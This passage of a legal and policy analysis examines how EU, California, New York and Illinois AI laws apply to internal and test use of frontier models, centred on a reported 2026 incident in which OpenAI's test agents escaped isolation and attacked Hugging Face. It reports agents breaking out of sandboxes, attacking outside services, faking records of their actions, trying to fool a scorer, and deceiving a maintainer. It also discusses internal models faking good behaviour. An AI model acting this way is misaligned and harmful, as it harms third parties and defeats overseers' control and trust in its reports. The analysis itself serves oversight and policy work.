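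The best argument for regulating at release is that the date a company puts a model on sale is clear and public, so a regulator can check whether the required report came first. Internal use often has no clear starting point, but a hacking test does, because somebody decides to launch the agents. A rule could, for example, have required certain protections before OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

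A duty that began with each hacking evaluation would work less well for ordinary training. It would not have covered the May 8 escape attempt, which happened during a spreadsheet task. Lawmakers would need a broader rule to cover such cases, and that rule would also apply to a lot more harmless work.

### Release gates and the gap between internal and public models

Proposals for new checks still commonly place them at release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rules OpenAI requested in September 2026 included evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, independent assessment, and incident reporting.

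Such checks may do harm if they delay release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally in February 2026, argues that delay widens the gap between the models companies use and the models the public can see. During the delay, a company can keep using its strongest model to build the next one. If the internal model has harmful goals and does most of the research, it may pass those goals on to its successor. By the time the successor reaches a release test, it may be too late to intervene, because the successor might be able to fake good behavior and the company would be under great pressure to release it.

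The essay adds that a wide gap leaves society less prepared for what AI can do, concentrates power in a few companies, and keeps the best models from outside safety researchers. It argues that limited access for selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down as well.

The essay considers several replies. Delaying release can prevent misuse, at least in the short term. It also stops competitors from using the model in their own research or copying it from its outputs, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside of early release. A delay might also be a political step towards limits on internal use. One reader agreed with the advice to slow development and internal use, but questioned the focus on takeovers by released models, guessing that internal models pose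 a much greater risk.

Whether a release requirement widens the gap between internal use and public release depends on how long it delays the model. AI Futures Notes lists California's law among those that have delayed releases or could do so, but a duty to publish a report before release is unlikely to add months. The essay's main example, the delay of Mythos, was Anthropic's own choice. Government restrictions are more likely to widen the gap. In June 2026, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But AI Futures Notes acknowledges that the export controls on Claude Fable may also have delayed internal use.

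Faster release would not have prevented the July intrusion either. The essay is about the capability gap between public and internal models, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and customers using the release configuration could not have learned how the copies without production safeguards behaved.

The essay's concern about liability is that making companies pay for substantial harm would delay public release without affecting internal use. This assumes that internal use can't cause direct harm, but the July attack showed that it can. Hawley has outlined a bill that would make companies liable for the actions of recklessly designed agents. As MeriTalk describes it, this liability would apply whether or not the company had released the agent. It could therefore cover an attack during a test, but only after the victim had suffered damage.

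The objection to release gates is weaker against rules that also restrict internal use, as several proposals from 2026 would. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

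Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. It would let a federal judge suspend a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could take a case to the judge, and that the bill would bar all other agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report when a model is released, but it would also impose duties that cover internal use. Large developers would have to describe how they decide whether to use a model internally and send the government regular summaries of the risks. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess those risks at least every six months. These duties would apply even to a prototype that its developer never intended to sell, although the bill focuses on catastrophic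 risks and might not require much protection against smaller attacks.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September was voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She had published an outline but not the full text, so it was unclear whether the new version would change the definition of deployment.

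## What European Union law covers before and outside release

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Unlike California's law, it does not state whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026) calls this an open question but argues that the Act can cover most internal use. The argument depends on the Act's distinction between AI models and AI systems.

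The Act originally dealt only with AI systems built for a specific purpose. Lawmakers added a part on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI's commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a setup that puts the model to use. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents, with their harness and tools, would be systems with a model inside.

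The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical threats.

### Placing on the market and putting into service

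The Act applies when a company places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

The main basis for applying the Act to internal use is the phrase "own use". The definition of an AI system does not limit who may operate it, so Pistillo reads the phrase to include a developer that gives an internal system to its own staff in the EU. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system under their own authority, and foreign companies whose system produces output that people use in the EU. An American developer could therefore run a research system entirely in the United States and still come under the Act by sharing the results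 with its European office.

The meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear for an internal system. A hacking test that a company runs in the United States for staff there might meet none of these conditions, even if the agents went on to attack a server in Europe.

### From an internal system to the model inside it

The Act applies to a system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but it applies to a model on its own only when the company places it on the market. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model that a company never places on the market. Article 3(63) supports that reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement.

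Pistillo answers with Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act. It treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually need tools, permissions and other software to be useful, so most internal use would bring the model under the Act. Kwon and Casper also accept that internal models can come under the Act this way. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would still apply to internal systems built on narrower and often less dangerous models.

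The argument's weak point is that it relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Pistillo applies this rule himself when he rejects a reading of another recital that would widen the research exemption. A developer could use the same rule against Recital 97, because Article 3 defines market placement as making a model available on the EU market, and a tool for a company's own staff is not obviously on any market.

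Recital 97 also excludes a developer's own model from the duties for models if the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exclusion only in a footnote, but it could determine whether those duties apply in many of the cases he discusses.

A broader reading would treat internal business use alone as market placement. The European Commission's guidelines partly support this by listing a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement. EU product guidance also describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. However, Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

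### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as only confirming when the Act starts to apply. The exclusion ends when the company starts using the system, even if the company never sells it. He finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers everything from early experiments to safety training or only some of that work.

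Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts such work with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while making better use of a company's chips or fixing vulnerabilities in its current systems would be product-oriented.

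Pistillo himself points out problems with the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on a vast scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A discovery made for its own sake may also end up in the next commercial model.

The most useful part of the comparison is the requirement for controlled conditions. According to guidance from the EU's chemicals agency, researchers must take measures to minimise exposure of people and the environment. Pistillo suggests that this may be why the law regulates such research more lightly. By that logic, a hacking test in a poorly isolated sandbox would have a weak claim to the exemption. But the AI Act's text sets no such condition, so a court would have to infer it.

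### A capability test, a research prototype and a coding agent

Developers have the strongest argument that the Act does not apply when they test the capabilities of a model they have not yet released or started using, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. The argument is weaker once the model is on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, a day after agents in its tests reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the release included the EU, the Act covered the model by the time of the attack. OpenAI could still argue that it had never put the test setup itself into service.

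A developer might also build a research-only harness around a general-purpose model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that, because of the word "or", the system could be exempt even when the model inside it is not.

Research prototypes are the most disputed case. Read literally, Article 3(63) would permanently exclude a prototype like OpenAI's, because a model that is never placed on the market is always in the period before placement. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover the prototype once staff in the EU used it in a working system. The scientific exemption would probably not help OpenAI, since training a model for persistence and collaboration looks more like improving its capabilities than pure science. But if staff only ever tested the prototype, Article 2(8) might still exclude it.

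An internal coding agent is the clearest case for coverage. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that builds such an agent and makes it available to its technical staff worldwide, including those in the EU. The staff use it for real work, so the testing exclusion no longer applies. Recital 97's exclusion for internal processes would also be hard to claim at a company where AI writes most of the code. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that about 90% of the company's internal code was AI-generated.

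The Act's main duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, so they would add little for a coding agent. But the agent could bring the powerful model it runs on within the Act's scope. The Act therefore covers an everyday internal tool more clearly than a hacking test with the safeguards off, although the test may be more dangerous to outsiders.

### The duty to notify the Commission

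A developer's duty to notify the Commission about a model can begin well before release, while the model is still in training. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the U.S. Senate bill. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will.

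The notice gives the Commission early warning of a model that the developer plans to sell in the EU. A developer that never means to sell a prototype could argue that Article 3(63) keeps the model out of the Act and that it owes no notice. The Commission also learns little from a notice about how the developer runs the model, because the threshold depends on training, not on refusals, filters or tools.

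### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups listed on its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. CSET describes adherence as creating a presumption that a company complies with the Act, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

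Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or new access to tools. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and this limit covers their own use of the model. All signatories must consider the risks of large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

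The Code also handles changes in configuration well. It generally counts all versions of a model that contribute to its systemic risk as one model, expressly including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. OpenAI therefore could not treat GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers as a separate research model outside the Code.

These commitments apply only to models that the Act already covers, so they do not settle whether it covers a prototype. Signatories also set their own levels of acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could justify weaker internal safeguards by describing its internal environment as lower-risk.

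A signatory makes its most detailed disclosure in the model report, which it must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI regulation, by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the versions on sale or in use and the safeguards on each. It compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully elicited, and explains how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models.

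The company must update the report if a change seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include giving the model access to more tools and more computing power when it runs. A test with reasoning budgets as large as those in July could therefore require an update for a model already on sale. However, the company judges whether the change is serious enough.

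Kwon and Casper find that the main document for a model that stays internal is the company's general safety framework, which sets out procedures for managing risk and contains far less about any particular model. A near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, can still require the company to reassess the framework. The takeover of OpenAI's package service in June arguably qualifies.

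### Testing with the fewest safeguards

The Code's appendices require much of what OpenAI was doing in July. Evaluators must minimise the risk of underestimating a model and be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about. They must have suitable access to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must also have enough budget to find and fix refusals that artificially lower the score. After release, independent evaluators must also get free access to the least restricted version and to its chain of thought, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

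The Code is much less specific about containing these versions. Most of its security appendix is about protecting weights from theft. Signatories encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, restrict who can reach them and check the backgrounds of staff with access. They must plan for outside attackers, including a group of about ten professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

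The appendix also treats a company's own models as a possible insider threat and calls for sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. The July agents instead attacked another company over the network. A sandbox that stops weights from leaving could still allow such an attack.

Several broader provisions are more relevant. Companies must install tools to detect intrusions on all their networks and have a security team respond to alerts in a timely and effective manner. A regulator could reasonably ask whether OpenAI met that standard in June, when its staff traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue. The general commitment to keep cyber risks acceptable might also require a company to cut a test off from the internet.

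But the Code sets no network limits for hacking tests and no rule for when to stop them. When evaluators get deeper access to a model, the company must take appropriate security measures, but these need only address risks to the model's own security. Signatories therefore have clear instructions to test without safeguards, but must work out for themselves how to protect others during the tests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a "serious incident"

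Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and lawmakers did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, and the intrusion fits none of them easily.

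The first is death or serious harm to someone's health, and there is no sign of either. The second is serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI does not regard Hugging Face as critical infrastructure under EU law, and the company locked out the last agents within about two days.

The third is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. LawAI finds no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement. This finding could change if the private data the agents reached included sensitive personal information.

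That leaves serious harm to property or the environment, which LawAI considers the only plausible option. But "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least in rules about AI systems, and the agents stole credentials and code without damaging anything physical. On a narrow reading, OpenAI had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. LawAI argues that this covers a model that attacks someone else, because a model that copies out its own weights is also the attacker. The argument is only partly convincing, since the victim in that case is still the developer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose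 AI Models* offers firmer support, because it requires a report if the involvement of a signatory's model led to a serious cybersecurity breach and does not limit who the victim may be.

Neither document binds the courts. LawAI defends the wider reading by appealing to the duty's purpose, which is to tell regulators about systemic risks they could not otherwise see. The EU's Court of Justice considers purpose and context as well as wording. Neither document explains when a breach becomes "serious", though LawAI points to the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their faked transcripts. The Commission's separate draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't help because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it covers only high-risk AI systems.

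Which model was responsible also matters. Most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased prototype, and LawAI doubts that it could have triggered the duty on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol offers a better basis, because it was on sale by the time of the attack and the model's role need only be indirect. LawAI argues that once Sol had triggered the duty, a report would have to cover the prototype as well, or it would leave out the main cause. Kwon and Casper go further and read the Code's incident duty as covering even models that a company never releases. Their reading suits the purpose of the duty, but it assumes that the Act covers such models.

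The Code sets the deadline for the first report by the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Time allowed after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

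OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have ended on July 25. The same deadline applies if a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model played a role. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

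The Commission has also published a reporting template for systemic-risk models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template shows developers concretely what the law expects. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Enforcement

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain the difference in reporting.

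The Commission could not yet penalise a breach of the model rules when these incidents happened, because its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Under the Act, it can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

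The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". Gaps in the Code therefore matter more. If a company follows the Code's detailed rules on protecting weights, the Commission may pay little attention to how the company isolates a hacking test.

The Commission also cannot withdraw a prototype that was never on the market. It would have to rely on requests for information, safety measures and fines, and would first have to show that the Act applied. LawAI cites a view that a developer who intends to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. Even on that view, the Commission could act only after a dangerous test had ended, and the view does not extend to models that the developer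 never intends to sell.

LawAI proposes that the AI Office amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and that near misses count when they reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It would also extend the reporting duty to internal models that have a substantial impact in the EU, though it is unsure whether the current Act allows this. As an alternative or addition, it suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. That protection could encourage reports even where it is unclear whether the duty applies, but a company that feared bad publicity more than a fine might still not report.

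Information the AI Office gathers could also reach regulators outside the EU, because Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, urge the United States to use this route because US state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

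## What California, New York and Illinois law covers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that expressly covers internal use, unlike the EU's AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so these state laws are the closest it has to binding rules for unreleased models. Only California's was in force in July 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

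### Internal use under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

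None of these definitions depends on whether the developer releases the model or on what the model refuses. If OpenAI's prototype was above the computing threshold, it was a frontier model. A helpful-only version of a frontier model would also count, because the total includes the computing power used for the original training and any later changes.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

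Another provision requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Because "extensively" is undefined, it could be unclear whether this provision covers a model like OpenAI's prototype, which few staff used but which ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The word limits only this review before use, and the framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use even if the company uses the model very little.

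SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, called this a "very light-touch approach" in which developers explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a company must keep any commitment it publishes. For example, a company could decide for itself whether to isolate hacking tests from the internet, but if its framework included a promise to do so, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

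Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The law doesn't specify which configurations developers must assess. A company could assess the risk from its staff's everyday coding agent and leave out a test of the model's hacking ability run without classifiers, unless its own framework required it to include that test.

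### What public reports leave out

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

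SB 53 doesn't require a report for a prototype that stays inside the company, because the prototype is never deployed. For a model that goes on sale, the report doesn't have to list the reduced-refusal configurations that staff use or describe how those configurations behave.

Late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summaries that remain are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

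Trusted access can count as deployment, but it may not require a new report. The retraining behind GPT-5.6-Cyber was almost certainly a substantial modification, but Daybreak Blue only removes filters, which may not qualify. SB 53 lets large developers define in their own frameworks how they determine whether a modification is substantial, so one company could publish a new report after removing filters while another could decide it didn't need to.

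### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty covers unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

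SB 53 defines four kinds of incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

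A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, the same scale of harm as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

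Intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, so the law avoids the dispute in the EU over whether property means only physical objects. A fall in a company's share price does not count.

Deception is the only category of incident that requires no actual harm, and the only one with an exception for evaluations. The Assembly committee's list of changes made to the bill in response to opponents includes narrowing some categories to incidents that result in harm, dropping independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

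### How the categories apply to the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion clearly falls outside the first three categories. The categories for weights and loss of control require death or injury, and there is no sign of either, so neither category applies even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The known damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. That threshold would be almost meaningless if a smaller attack of the same kind counted as a catastrophic risk materialising, though someone could argue for that reading.

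On August 10, California's Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason: the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exception, which covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit working attacks on software.

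The exception would clearly apply to OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which testers pushed the model to evade monitoring. Other cases are harder to classify. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. The breakout was the purpose of the test, but building that route arguably was not.

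The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, also described the exception more narrowly. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a 2025 press release from his office, gives the example of a developer that catches a model lying about how well its controls work "during routine testing", and says the developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophic harm. A press release does not bind a court, but this one suggests that Wiener did not mean to exempt every test.

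OpenAI arguably had a duty to report deception. Some of its agents faked records of their own actions, and many looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, so deceiving it could count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of behavior in the definition of catastrophic risk.

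This argument has two weaknesses. First, a test scorer is not obviously a form of monitoring, and the faked records that METR found were small trials. Breaking out through a software flaw subverts a control but isn't necessarily deceptive. Second, the law requires the model to use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" increased catastrophic risk, and the attack itself is much better evidence of that risk than the faked records. The state's conclusion is the more natural reading, mainly because of the harm thresholds and the narrow definition of deception.

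Removing the evaluation exception would therefore change little. The May 8 escape attempt happened in ordinary training, where the exception doesn't apply, but the agent attacked a service rather than deceiving anyone. The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities in AISI's test deceived a software maintainer rather than the model's developer.

Only California's attorney general, not the Office of Emergency Services, can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

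A duty to report might have added little in this case. A 15-day deadline from July 20 would have ended on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. The legal gap matters more when a company does not disclose an incident. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others had not necessarily avoided them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

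### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. That was five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

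Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and the New York and Illinois laws copy California's four categories of critical safety incident almost word for word, including the harm thresholds and the exception for evaluations. An identical intrusion in 2027 would probably fall outside all three laws.

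The clearest difference is the deadline. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't wait for its investigation to reach a firm conclusion. For an incident that came to light on July 20, the deadline would be July 23 instead of August 4 under California law. The shorter deadline only helps if the event is reportable.

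New York's text (New York State Senate, 2026) is slightly stricter than California's about frameworks. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including internal use. They must also provide internal-use summaries every three months unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule, whereas a company in California can set its own.

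The New York office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might ask for information about near misses or tests with reduced refusals without a new law. It could not change the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, and a company might challenge a rule that had the same effect.

New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A commercial model sold in the state would be covered, but a research prototype built and run entirely elsewhere might not be. In the July attack, the law might therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype.

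Starting January 1, 2027, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to report incidents and summarize any assessments they make of internal-use risk, but it doesn't require a framework for making those assessments until January 1, 2028. The delay has less practical effect because California already requires the largest developers to have a framework.

Illinois also defines deployment a little more narrowly. It excludes third-party access mainly for "researching" a model, as well as for developing or evaluating it. A developer could therefore give a university a helpful-only model to study without being required to publish a transparency report. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires annual outside audits.

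| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Third-party access that is not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
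| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

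These maximum penalties are small compared with the EU's, which can rise with a company's turnover.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents, which covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

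This definition would fit the July intrusion and the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company's data. It has no threshold for deaths or financial damage, and an attempt might be enough because the definition uses the word "could". But it would not cover the June takeover of OpenAI's own package service, since no third party's confidential information was at stake. The proposed security duties might have addressed that weakness.

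According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, which it supported only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found the company's account of its support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He thought it was useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release, because the idea is still new to many of them.

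Critics also saw a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the new duties would burden smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his comments and notes that OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier in a letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI has also acknowledged that its own new safeguards caused great cost and delays to its research.

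The concern about incumbents has some merit, but SB 53's existing thresholds limit it. Most start-ups train their models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law wouldn't affect them. A new company that exceeded that threshold could face high costs if the monitoring duty applied to every frontier developer, as incident reporting does now. Lawmakers could limit the duty to companies with revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company's model might be just as capable of attacking outsiders.

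### Would SB 1047 have applied?

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a way to shut a model down. Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Eight California members of Congress had urged him to reject it, calling its concerns hypothetical.

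Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident because the bill could have been triggered in several ways. He didn't say which of these applied, so the claim is hard to assess. Requiring a shutdown mechanism would probably have made little difference in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but decided to let it continue. Audits might have exposed the weak isolation earlier if the auditors had examined research environments as well as products.

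Calvin argued more cautiously that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna called for a federal body to regulate reinforcement learning, the type of training he blamed for the incident. Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but thought more work was needed.

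### Implementation and possible changes

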